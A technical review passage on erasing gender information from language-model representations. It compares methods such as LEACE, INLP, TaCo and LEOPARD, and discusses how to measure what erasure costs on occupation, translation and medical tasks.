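| BERT large | male | 81.6% | 75.7% | 78.2% |
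| BERT large | female | 78.1% | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| BERT base | male | 75.2% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| BERT base | female | 71.2% | 53.1% | 58.4% |
| ELECTRA | male | 68.0% | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| ELECTRA | female | 62.4% | 28.0% | 64.2% |

The plain filter, which was meant to reduce gender bias, did far more damage for women than for men. ELECTRA found the right pronoun for only 28% of the women but for more of the men than before, which suggests that it defaulted to "he" when it couldn't detect the gender. The sparing filter reversed this damage and raised ELECTRA's accuracy above its original level. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that stereotyped words had been misleading the model. The same filter helped BERT base much less, recovering about 5 of the 18 points that the model had lost on female pronouns under the plain filter.

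Keeping factual gender can make a system less fair. Limisiewicz and Mareček warn that a classifier could easily read a person's gender from the filtered vectors of a CV, so their method doesn't suit tasks such as predicting professions from biographies. An employer may want a screening system to have no access to an applicant's gender, even though a chatbot needs to keep track of the fact that a user is a woman.

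### Giving each profession two scores

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, measured how much each kind of gender affects a model's choice of pronoun. They took professions from the list of Bolukbasi and colleagues, each of which has a factual score $x_f$ and a stereotypical score $x_s$. Both run from −1 for female to 1 for male. They put each profession into prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" and recorded $y$, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". Then they fitted the line

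$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

For Llama 2 13B, $a_s$ was 0.244, $a_f$ was 0.322 and $b$ was 0.097. For a profession that was neutral by both stereotype and definition, "he" was thus about 10 points more likely than "she". Making the profession fully male by stereotype added 24 points to this gap, and making it fully male by definition added 32, so stereotypes had about three-quarters of the effect of definitions.

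Limisiewicz and colleagues then used LEACE to edit the model's weights. They chose what to erase from prompts about 219 professions, none of which has a gender by definition. The effect of stereotypes fell by 60%, to 0.098, but the effect of factual gender also fell by 51%, to 0.159. (The same paper proposes a method, 2DAMA, that tries to protect factual gender during the edit.)

Both numbers may have fallen partly because the model became less likely to produce any pronoun at all. Because $y$ is a difference between two probabilities, it shrinks when both probabilities fall, even if the ratio of "he" to "she" stays the same. The log ratio that Limisiewicz and Mareček used in 2022 doesn't have this problem.

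### GKnow

Veloso and Schütze built GKnow, a set of 91,490 short prompts, to test how far factual and stereotypical gender share the same parts of a network. Each prompt contains one clue to gender, and the expected answer is another. There are five kinds of clue: pronouns, explicit words such as "woman", first names, nouns with factual gender, and stereotyped terms. The clue and the answer are always of different kinds, which gives 20 types of prompt. The eight types that involve a stereotyped term count as stereotypical. For example, "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" both have "she" as the expected answer, but the first counts as factual and the second as stereotypical.

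The experiments used 6,992 of the prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7b, which are both small by current standards. The main analysis covers only prompts where the expected answer is a pronoun or a word such as "female", because the models rarely produced the expected name or noun.

In the first experiment, Veloso and Schütze looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections inside the network that are enough to do a task. For each prompt, they made a counterpart about a person of the opposite gender. They scored each connection by estimating how much the answer would change if that connection carried its value from the counterpart instead. Then they kept enough of the highest-scoring connections to recover at least 80% of the model's performance with those connections alone. The smallest circuits they considered had 10,000 connections, less than 1% of the total.

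Llama appears to use much of the same circuitry for gender by definition and gender by stereotype. A circuit found with stereotypical prompts ("The nurse identifies as") recovered the full performance on factual ones ("She identifies as"), which would be unlikely if the network handled the two separately. Circuits found with nouns such as "sister" also worked well on stereotypical prompts. Whether a prompt asked for a gender or a pronoun mattered somewhat more. Circuits for naming a gender recovered an average of 77.2% of performance on other prompts that asked for a gender, and 72.9% on prompts that asked for a pronoun. Olmo's circuits also overlapped heavily, although in the middle layers they ran through different kinds of components.

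Some of this overlap is to be expected, because "the nurse" and "the sister" both lead to "she", so the two circuits must share whatever produces that word at the end. The two kinds of gender could still be separate in earlier layers.

The second experiment switched off individual neurons, a method several other researchers had proposed for reducing bias. Veloso and Schütze ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the expected answer, using only stereotypical prompts, as someone trying to remove stereotypes would. Then they set the top 10 or top 50 neurons to zero. The table shows how Llama divided its probability between the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

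| Prompts | Neurons off | Expected | Opposite gender | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical | 10 | 63.6% | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| Stereotypical | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual | 0 | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual | 10 | 90.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Factual | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

On stereotypical prompts, the edit had roughly the desired effect, moving the model away from the stereotype and mostly towards neutral words. But it also lowered the probability of correct answers on factual prompts, such as "she" for a sister, and nearly half of that lost probability went to the opposite gender. Before the edit, Llama preferred the expected answer on every factual test prompt. With 50 neurons turned off, it preferred the wrong gender on 5.5% of them and a neutral word on another 5.0%. The side effect also grew faster than the benefit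 as more neurons were turned off. With 10 off, the stereotypical answer lost three times as much probability as the factual one, but with 50 off, it lost less than twice as much.

Switching off 50 random neurons changed practically nothing, so the damage came from these neurons in particular. Veloso and Schütze also switched off 50 neurons that mattered only for stereotypical prompts. The expected answer's probability rose by 0.3 points on both kinds of prompt, and no preferred answer changed. Evidently, the neurons that carried the stereotype in Llama were also involved in factual gender. In Olmo, one neuron that mattered for predicting pronouns after "nurse", after "sister" and after "Mary" makes words such as "spokesman" more likely and "she", "her" and "woman" less likely.

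Setting neurons to their average value instead of zero did less damage to Llama. With 50 neurons changed this way, the expected answer fell to 61.5% on stereotypical prompts and to 88.2% on factual ones. The same procedure backfired on Olmo. It reduced the stereotypical answer from 63.7% to 49.8% and the factual one from 90.1% to 57.5%, a drop more than twice as large, even though the edit was aimed at stereotypes.

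This is strong evidence against switching off neurons to remove stereotypes, at least in models of this size. It's weaker evidence that the two kinds of gender can't be separated at all, because a neuron is a fixed unit that can take part in several computations. Limisiewicz and Mareček could choose their own coordinates, and in ELECTRA they separated the two signals fairly well.

### Tests that miss the damage

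A researcher who tested the edited Llama only on stereotypes would have called the edit a success. StereoSet, a widely used test of bias, has the same limitation. Each item offers a stereotyped ending, an anti-stereotyped ending and a meaningless one, and a model seems less biased when probability moves from the stereotyped ending to the anti-stereotyped one. On the gender items, this shift counts as progress even if it happens because the model has become worse at telling the genders apart. StereoSet can't detect that loss because it has no comparison set in which the gendered answer is correct by definition.

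On the 104 StereoSet items that Veloso and Schütze could use, turning off 50 neurons lowered the probability of the stereotyped ending from 65.3% to 62.6% and raised that of the anti-stereotyped ending from 26.3% to 27.6%. Both changes are in the desired direction, but neither is statistically significant. GKnow's own stereotypical prompts illustrate the problem better, because the fall from 67.7% to 47.0% would look excellent if the factual prompts were ignored.

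DiFair, a 2023 benchmark, adds the missing comparison. It consists of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with a word left out. Some contain no clue to gender, while others contain a pronoun, a name, or a historical or biological reference that determines it. For each sentence, the benchmark compares the probabilities a model assigns to the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word. The gap should be small when there is no clue and large when there is one.

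Before the edit, Llama's gap was 6.5 points without a clue and 45.6 points with one. Turning off ten neurons reduced the first gap by 0.6 points, which could be chance, and the second by 5.3 points, which was statistically significant. So on DiFair, the edit had a clear effect only on sentences where preferring one gender was correct. The sample is small (63 sentences without a clue and 49 with one), and the doubts about names and pregnancy also apply to DiFair, which accepts both names and biology as clues.

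### Languages with grammatical gender

Spanish and French assign a gender to every noun, including nouns for things. In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine. A model needs these genders to choose the right articles and adjective endings, and they are neither stereotypes nor facts about any person. An eraser that removed every trace of gender would also damage the model's grammar.

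In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to isolate grammatical gender in four BERT-like models. They put about 6,000 nouns for things in each language into bland template sentences and subtracted the average feminine vector from the average masculine one. They then removed the resulting direction from other nouns for things and from 100 pairs of occupation nouns, such as "actor" and "actriz".

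In BETO, a Spanish model, this removed 98% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things and kept 92% of the gap between male and female occupations. In CamemBERT, a French model, the figures were 99% and 78%. A single direction therefore contains most of the grammatical gender of things but only a small part of the gender of people. Xiao and Li give inconsistent descriptions of the direction along which they measured the gaps. The scores only make sense if it differs from the direction they removed, because otherwise both gaps would be zero afterwards. The scores also don't show whether the remaining gap between occupations reflects factual gender or stereotype. "Actriz" is female by definition, but its vector may also contain stereotypes about actresses.

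This difference matters in translation. English "the doctor" must become either "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin" in German. If the English sentence refers to the doctor as "he" or "she", the pronoun determines which is correct. Limisiewicz and colleagues applied their LEACE-based edit to a translation model and tested it on WinoMT, a set of such sentences. In Czech, the edit reduced the model's advantage on stereotypical roles over unusual ones from 26.3 to 21.6 points, but widened the gap between its scores for men and women from 2.1 to 17.7. In German, the advantage on stereotypical roles shrank from 30.5 to 20.5 points, while the gap between men and women grew from 3.7 to 10.0.

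### Where definitions stop helping

The distinction works for "waitress" and "nurse" because a dictionary definition shows whether a word implies a gender, but it works less well for facts about how common something is. Bolukbasi and colleagues exempted "ovarian cancer" from erasure but not "breast cancer", which men can also get. Their method therefore moves "breast cancer" to the exact midpoint between "he" and "she", even though the disease is far more common in women and a model that helps doctors should retain that fact. Limisiewicz and Mareček define gender bias as any link between a word and the gender that usually goes with it, regardless of the facts in the text. By that definition, linking breast cancer to women is the same kind of bias as linking nursing to women.

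The crowd workers had no clear answer either. Of the ten who rated the analogy "she is to breast cancer as he is to lymphoma", three called it appropriate and two called it a stereotype, so at least half gave it neither label. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that gendered associations can capture useful statistics in some applications, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality. That advice is reasonable for one of their examples, a search engine that ranks the web pages of computer science students, but a system that estimates a patient's risk of breast cancer would lose one of its best predictors by following it.

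## How the loss is measured, with occupation as the test case

Researchers usually measure the loss from erasure by comparing how accurately a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies before and after the edit. If accuracy falls, the classifier may have stopped using gender as a clue, or the edit may have removed information about jobs. Distinguishing between these explanations first requires understanding how a biography connects gender to a job.

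### How a biography links gender and occupation

A surgeon's biography can reveal her gender in several ways. It may contain an explicit marker, such as "she" or a first name. The work described may differ, since a woman may be more likely than a man to mention women's health. Men and women may also describe the same career in different styles. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn profiles in which women were more modest about their accomplishments. The occupation is also a clue, because in a dataset where most surgeons are men, a plain account of surgical training suggests that the surgeon is a man.

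An eraser could in principle delete markers and style without losing any facts about the job. The other two links are harder to remove, because "women's health" describes the surgeon's work and the classifier needs information about surgical training.

Names and gendered words are only part of what reveals gender in a biography. In *TaCo*, Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict gender from biographies, which it did with 99% accuracy. They then replaced every first name with "Sam" and swapped gendered words for neutral ones. A new RoBERTa trained on the edited biographies still reached 90% accuracy.

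Some of that 90% comes from the professions themselves. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, removed this effect by giving the men and the women in each profession equal total weight. If there are 90 female nurses and 10 male ones, each woman counts one-ninth as much as each man, so being a nurse no longer indicates gender. They trained a simple classifier on biographies without first names, pronouns or titles, and it still predicted gender correctly 68% of the time. Its weights for individual words agreed fairly well with students' ratings of how masculine or feminine 600 words sound, so what it had learned was recognisably about gender.

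Some gendered words are good evidence about a job. The classifier treated "computer" as slightly masculine, but few people would object if a system used the word to recognise software engineers. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a word *task-relevant* for a profession if it is significantly more common among women in that profession than among other women, and the same holds for men.

The test compares women only with women and men only with men, which screens out words that predict a job only because they predict gender. For example, "husband" may be more common in nurses' biographies than in surgeons' only because more nurses are women. It passes only if both female and male nurses mention husbands more than other people of their gender do. For a typical profession, about 60% of words passed.

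The test can also reject words that describe the job. If female nurses often mentioned midwifery and male nurses rarely did, the test would treat "midwifery" as irrelevant to nursing. A word that passes, such as "computer", may still carry some information about gender.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, separated the links by removing them one at a time. They started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. To rule out differences in qualifications, they paired men's résumés with women's that listed the same degree and field and similar experience and skills, which left 174,000 pairs. They then measured how well a classifier could tell the genders apart. Their score is the probability that it ranks a random woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a random man's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

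Matching qualifications lowered the score only from 0.88 to 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links lowered it to 0.78, and removing words such as "waitress" and "sorority" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies made no further difference. A more capable language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. It relied on words such as "eagle" and "scout" for men and "ballet" and "wellesley" for women, but also on job-related words such as "forklift" and "receptionist".

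Next, Parasurama and Sedoc deleted up to 40,000 of the words that best predicted gender. They also ran a second model on the same résumés to predict which applicants had received a callback. Its predictions remained about as good until roughly 10,000 words had been deleted and the gender score had fallen to about 0.7. Deleting more words made the predictions worse, and hiding gender almost completely made the second model useless.

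The gender scores probably overstate how much gender information was removed, because Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the gender classifier after deleting words, and a retrained one might have detected gender from the words that remained. The callback results have a more basic problem, because a callback is a recruiter's decision. If the recruiters favoured men, a model with less information about gender will predict their decisions less well, even if it assesses applicants' skills as well as before.

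### Why a fall in accuracy is ambiguous

Job titles are a cleaner target than callbacks, but a fall in accuracy is still ambiguous. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women. As in the earlier example, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, and everyone else is a nurse. For both men and women in each job, 60% of the biographies make the job clear, and the other 40% would fit either job.

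A classifier with access to gender gets all the clear biographies right. For the ambiguous ones, it guesses "surgeon" for men and "nurse" for women, which is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 92\%$$

Suppose erasure only stops the classifier from using gender. The classifier then has to guess on the ambiguous biographies and gets half of them right, so accuracy falls to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$. If erasure also makes a sixth of the clear biographies ambiguous, 50% of all biographies remain clear, and accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%$.

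Accuracy falls by 17 points after this last edit, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate that loss into parts. A *decorrelated test set* can. Its biographies are resampled so that gender and profession are statistically unrelated, which here means that half the surgeons and half the nurses are women. Guessing profession from gender is then right only half the time, so a classifier gains nothing from it.

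| Classifier | Ordinary test set | Decorrelated test set |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses ambiguous cases by gender | 92% | 80% |
| Doesn't use gender | 80% | 80% |
| Doesn't use gender, and a sixth of clear cases are blurred | 75% | 75% |

On the decorrelated set, the full edit lowers the classifier's score by only 5 points. Those 5 points came from knowledge of jobs, and the other 12 came from using gender as a clue. Whether the classifier should use gender this way is a separate question.

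Stopping a classifier from guessing by gender is also a much weaker requirement than full independence. The classifier that doesn't use gender still labels 68% of the men and 32% of the women as surgeons, because it can use the clear biographies, and more of the men's describe surgery. Full independence would require these two shares to be equal, and the base-rate bound would then limit accuracy to 70%, even for a classifier given everyone's job. On the ordinary test set, stopping the guessing lowers accuracy by 12 points, while full independence lowers it by at least 22.

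### Results on Bias in Bios

The published accuracy figures for erasers on Bias in Bios come from ordinary test sets, where gender and profession are linked as in the rest of the data. The figures therefore mix the two kinds of loss, though some are still informative.

The LEACE result is the easiest to interpret, because erasing gender lowered the profession classifier's accuracy by only 2 points. On an ordinary test set, accuracy falls both when the classifier loses gender as a useful clue and when it loses knowledge of jobs. Unless the edit also helped the classifier in some way, neither loss can have lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points. A larger fall would be harder to interpret, because either loss could account for most of it.

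But this limit applies only to the average over everyone, which depends mostly on the large professions. Professors make up 30% of the dataset and rappers about a third of one percent, so a classifier that stopped recognising rappers altogether would lower the average by at most about a third of a percentage point.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the classifier's gender gaps followed the share of women in each profession. Before erasure, the classifier tended to identify a profession correctly more often for women than for men if the profession had many women, and less often if it had few. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.87 to 0.39 after erasure. Refitting the classifier recovered some accuracy but also brought back much of the gap, perhaps because the refitted classifier used gender differences that remained within professions. A test set in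 which gender and profession are uncorrelated would help to show whether the recovered accuracy came from information about jobs or from new clues to gender.

TaCo, the method of Jourdan and colleagues, compresses the final-layer vectors into 20 components. It estimates how much each component contributes to predicting gender and to predicting profession by varying that component and measuring how much the predictions change. It then deletes the components that matter most for gender relative to profession.

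In RoBERTa, one component scored 32% for gender and 5% for profession and responded mainly to words such as "she" and "his". Another scored 12% for gender and 33% for profession and was mostly about professors. Deleting the first and keeping the second is an easy choice. A third scored 16% for gender and 12% for profession and responded to biographies of dietitians, software engineers and other professions with a strong gender imbalance. The choice is harder there, because deleting the component to remove gender also removes information about jobs.

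Jourdan and colleagues tested TaCo on four language models and plotted the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe against the drop in profession accuracy. TaCo reduced the probe's accuracy well below what LEACE achieved, with little loss of profession accuracy. They argue that no model can recover what TaCo deletes, but this is true only of the deleted components, and even the component about professors contributed to predicting gender. The plots also don't distinguish the two kinds of loss. A one-point drop in profession accuracy could come from deleting pronouns, which the classifier had used as a shortcut, or from deleting the component about dietitians.

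*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports much larger losses for its method, LEOPARD, which is designed to defeat nonlinear probes. LEOPARD keeps a chosen number of BERT's 768 dimensions and discards the rest. It selects them so that the whole distributions of men's and women's vectors, not just their averages, match as closely as possible. The best version applies LEACE first. In the table, the gap is the root mean square, over the 28 professions, of the difference between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier labels correctly. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear erasers. A dash means the paper's tables give no figure.

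| Eraser | Gender accuracy of a nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.156 |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions kept | – | 72.7% | 0.104 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions kept | – | 70.1% | 0.106 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | – |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |

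Random guessing would get gender right 53.5% of the time, so with 150 dimensions LEOPARD hides gender almost completely, but profession accuracy falls by 14.5 points. The loss of gender as a shortcut probably explains little of that drop. Gender is a weak clue to most professions (its strongest correlation with any of the 28 is only 0.20), and LEACE removed every linear trace of it while lowering accuracy by only 2 points. Most of the 14.5 points must therefore come from lost knowledge of jobs. Some of this knowledge may have been tied up with gender, and some may have disappeared because LEOPARD discards 618 dimensions. We can't separate these two causes using the accuracy figures either.

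Saillenfest and Lemberger also erased race from tweets, using a dataset in which race and sentiment are unrelated. FaRM and KRaM each reduced a probe's accuracy on race from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. On the biographies, the same two methods lowered profession accuracy by 24 and 29 points. This difference is consistent with correlation causing most of the damage, but the two cases differ in other ways. Sentiment has two values while profession has 28, and the network that produced the tweet vectors had already been trained to predict sentiment. Akbari and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied only the strength of the link between race and sentiment.

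### Worst-group accuracy and gender gaps

Average accuracy can hide how a model performs on female surgeons or male pastors, so many researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

In the surgeon and nurse example, the classifier that guesses by gender gets every male surgeon and every female nurse right. It correctly classifies only the 60% of female surgeons and male nurses whose biographies are clear, so its worst-group accuracy is 60%. If an edit only stops the classifier from using gender, worst-group accuracy rises to 80%. If the edit also makes a sixth of the clear biographies unclear, worst-group accuracy is 75%. The full edit therefore looks like a 15-point improvement, even though it also removes information about occupation.

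The improvement helps the people concerned. Women are 20% of the surgeons in the example, but only 13% of the surgeons that the original classifier finds, because it misses 40% of the women and none of the men. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the minority gender's share always shrinks in this way when a classifier recognises that gender less often than the majority in a profession. A recruiter who relied on such a classifier would make an existing imbalance worse. Worst-group accuracy measures this harm well, but it can rise even when the model loses knowledge.

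The gap between men and women has the same limitation. It can shrink because a classifier treats the two genders more alike or because it recognises fewer people of either gender. In the example, the gap falls from 40 points to zero with or without the blurring. In the biographies, KRaM more than halved the gap but also lowered profession accuracy from 80% to 51%. Both measures are also noisy when a group is small, as in Zhu and colleagues' results for pastors.

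Even when the gap is zero, a classifier can treat people of the same gender unequally. Cheng and colleagues tested a common correction that sets different decision thresholds for men and women so that the classifier recognises both equally often. The correction doesn't change how the classifier ranks the women, so if the classifier favoured women whose biographies read more like men's, it still does.

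To measure this, they correlated the profession classifier's confidence with how feminine each biography was, using only the women in each profession. A feminine style tended to lower the confidence in professions with few women and raise it in professions with many. Across the 28 professions, the correlation between this effect and the share of women was 0.85 for a classifier based on averaged word vectors, even though the gap was zero.

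Part of this correlation could be legitimate, because a masculine-sounding biography of a software engineer may just contain more about computers. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only words that had failed their test of task relevance. The correlation fell to 0.60, so job content explains some of the effect but not all of it. With BERT, the stronger model, it fell from 0.46 to −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of BERT's apparent bias therefore seems to have come from words that describe the job, and removing that bias would probably damage the model's knowledge of jobs too.

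### Word similarity

When an eraser isn't meant for a particular task, researchers often check whether the edited vectors still reflect the meanings of words. One test uses SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. In good vectors, these ratings correlate highly with how close the two words' vectors are.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applied this word-similarity test to an eraser that targets certain nonlinear traces of gender in word vectors. The correlation was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards, depending on the version of the eraser. However, a small neural network could still recover gender from the edited vectors 97% of the time. A method that leaves most of an attribute in place will also leave most other information in place, so the small drop in correlation does not by itself show that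 erasing gender does little damage. The same eraser lowered profession accuracy on BERT's vectors from 76.9% to 74.2%, a loss that a test of general word similarity would not predict.

Most word pairs in a general list have little to do with gender, so the test is least sensitive to changes in gender-related words, which are the most likely to suffer collateral loss. An eraser could move "nurse" away from "hospital" and "midwife" while barely changing the overall correlation.

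Another common test measures how many of a word's nearest neighbours remain its neighbours after the edit. Its results can differ sharply from human ratings. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied two versions of LEOPARD to word vectors, counting the closest half of all words as each word's neighbours. The versions preserved 75% and 76% of the neighbours, compared with 50% expected by chance. But on a different list of rated pairs, the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for one version and only to 0.64 for the other.

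### Removing random directions

Deleting hundreds of dimensions from a model's representations will do some damage whichever dimensions are chosen. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a control for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to erase grammatical information from BERT and measured how often BERT could still predict words. Then they deleted the same number of random directions and measured again. If the random deletion does as much harm as the targeted one, the harm isn't evidence that BERT was using the erased information.

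For broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, INLP deleted 264 directions, and BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the fall was specific to the directions INLP targeted. For syntactic roles, such as subject and object, INLP deleted 738 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but random deletion also reduced it to 12.3%, so very little of the fall was specific to the directions INLP targeted.

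*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats these experiments and adds LEACE. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any edit, and the table shows its accuracy after each one.

| Erased information | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic roles | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
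| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In two of the three cases, random deletion did more damage than INLP, so those results aren't evidence that BERT was using the grammar. LEACE deleted 12 to 45 directions, compared with 240 to 779 for INLP, and always did more damage than its control. For syntactic roles, INLP destroyed nearly all of the model's performance, while LEACE lowered it by only 7 points. Much of INLP's apparent effect on grammar was therefore general damage.

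One random deletion isn't enough, because the results vary. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. When as few as three random directions were kept, the models sometimes matched their original accuracy and sometimes did far worse. Belrose and colleagues dealt with this variation by drawing new random directions for every batch of text and averaging the results.

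The random-direction control is of little use when LEACE erases gender. LEACE deletes a single direction for an attribute with two values. Deleting even 12 random directions changed BERT's accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so almost any effect of LEACE will exceed the effect of deleting one random direction. A larger effect shows that the deleted direction mattered, but not whether it mattered because it contained information about gender or about jobs.

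Elazar and colleagues ran a second control that comes closer to answering this. After erasing an attribute, they gave its correct value back as a separate input and retrained the final layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing attribute can account for the loss. When they gave the broad parts of speech back, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%. For syntactic roles it rose only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information that the labels couldn't replace.

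With gender and occupation, this control understates the damage. In the surgeon example, erasure leaves only half of the biographies clear to the classifier. Once it gets gender back, it guesses the other half by gender and is right 80% of the time, so its accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 90\%$. That is only 2 points below the original 92%, although the classifier has lost 5 points' worth of knowledge about jobs. The restored gender label helps it guess the biographies that the edit blurred. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a model may use the restored label to make up for unrelated damage.

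### Perplexity and general benchmarks

*Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text. It is a function of the average prediction loss, and lower values are better. Belrose and colleagues measured this loss in several language models with part-of-speech information erased from every layer. For comparison, a model that predicts words only from how common they are has a loss of 2.90 bits per byte on the text they used for LLaMA. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did worse than that after erasure with SAL, but much better after erasure with LEACE.

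Perplexity works well for part of speech because every word has one, but gender matters for far fewer words. Suppose that one word in a hundred depends on gender, and that erasure lowers the probability of the correct word there from 90% to 50%. This is a serious failure, since the model can no longer choose between "he" and "she". The loss on each of these words rises by $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85 bits, but the average over all words rises by less than 0.01 bits. The unedited LLaMA's loss is about 4 bits per word, so the increase would be easy to miss.

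General benchmarks dilute the damage in the same way. If 10 out of 1,000 questions depend on gender and a model starts getting half of them wrong, its score falls by half a point. That is too small to distinguish from chance, because the margin of error on 1,000 questions is more than two points either way for a model that scores around 80%. Collections such as GKnow and DiFair avoid this problem by including only sentences that test gender. Reporting results for each profession separately avoids it for occupation.

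### The smallest useful set of tests

In the surgeon example, the two losses can be separated by measuring accuracy before and after erasure on both an ordinary test set and a decorrelated one. Accuracy on the decorrelated set falls from 80% to 75% because the model has lost some knowledge of jobs. Accuracy on the ordinary set falls by 17 points, 5 from that same lost knowledge and 12 because the model can no longer gain by guessing from gender.

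This subtraction assumes that the original classifier used gender only when the text was ambiguous. A real classifier may also let gender override clear evidence. Suppose this makes it misclassify a tenth of the clear biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. Its accuracy is then 54% for these two groups and 77%, instead of 80%, on the decorrelated set. After erasure, it scores 75% on that set. The subtraction now gives a loss of 2 points, although the real loss of knowledge is 5, because erasure also corrected the mistakes on clear biographies.

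The remedy is to balance the training data as well, giving men and women equal weight within each profession, as in the method of Cheng and colleagues. One classifier learns from the original vectors and another from the edited ones. Gender then does little to help either classifier predict the profession. In the example, they score 80% and 75%, and the loss of knowledge is again the difference, 5 percentage points.

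A small loss may only mean that the erasure failed, so these numbers should come with a nonlinear gender probe on the edited vectors, both overall and within single professions. Erasers that delete many dimensions, such as INLP and LEOPARD, need a second check. Deleting the same number of random dimensions several times, and testing on the decorrelated set, shows how much of the lost knowledge comes simply from deleting that many dimensions. The remaining loss is the best estimate of what the correlation between gender and jobs causes.

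Bias in Bios labels both gender and profession, so researchers could run all of these tests on existing erasers without collecting new data. The main obstacle is that some groups are small. The usual test set, a quarter of the biographies, includes only about 350 rappers. If a tenth of them are women, an accuracy of 80% for those 35 women has a standard error of about 7 points. A decorrelated test set gives the 35 women as much weight as the 315 men, so a reliable result for a profession like this would require many more biographies or pooling with similar professions.

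## Sex, race and medical knowledge

A system can sort biographies by profession without knowing whether a surgeon is a woman, but a doctor who reads a scan or estimates a risk often needs to know the patient's sex. It is harder to judge whether the doctor needs to know the patient's race, because race correlates with disease for reasons ranging from inherited variants to past discrimination.

### Kinds of medical link

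Organs differ in shape and size between men and women, so a model that outlines organs on a scan should draw them differently. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* and add that the same disease can look different in men and women. When breast tissue obscures part of an image, a model should be less confident in its diagnosis.

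Some diseases are also more common in one group than in another. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, give the example of lupus, which is much more common in women. A model should know this, but it would do harm if it learned that only women get lupus.

Race is a less direct clue. It sometimes stands in for ancestry, which affects the risk of inherited conditions such as sickle cell disease, and often for living conditions and access to care. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) suggests that Black patients' higher rates of colorectal cancer probably stem in part from differences in screening, access to care and environment.

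Medical records also reflect unequal care. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency department study in which men and women reported similar pain, but 56% of the men and only 45% of the women received an opioid. A model that learned to imitate those decisions would give women less pain relief.

Some links between race and medicine are based on false beliefs. In another study that Young and Matthews cite, half of a sample of White medical students and residents believed in biological differences between Black and White people that don't exist. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

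An erasure method such as LEACE treats all these links the same way, whether a difference between groups comes from heart size or from a history of undertreated pain.

### Hiding sex and race from a medical model

Neural networks can detect race in medical images even when doctors can't. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which networks recognised patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. A diagnostic model might therefore use race without anyone noticing. One response is to require a *demographically invariant* representation, one that is fully independent of the patient's group.

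Petersen and colleagues argue that an invariant representation, one that carries no information about a patient's group, is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Their first objection is that disease rates differ between groups. A breast cancer model with such a representation would have to flag equal shares of men and women, so it would make many avoidable mistakes. In a simulation, they gave two groups randomly chosen rates of each disease and tried to guess a patient's group from the diagnoses alone. The guesses became more accurate as the number of diseases increased. A model that diagnoses many diseases correctly therefore reveals a patient's group through its diagnoses.

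Linear guardedness causes a similar problem for linear risk scores. It makes the groups' average vectors equal, so a linear breast cancer score would be as high on average for men as for women.

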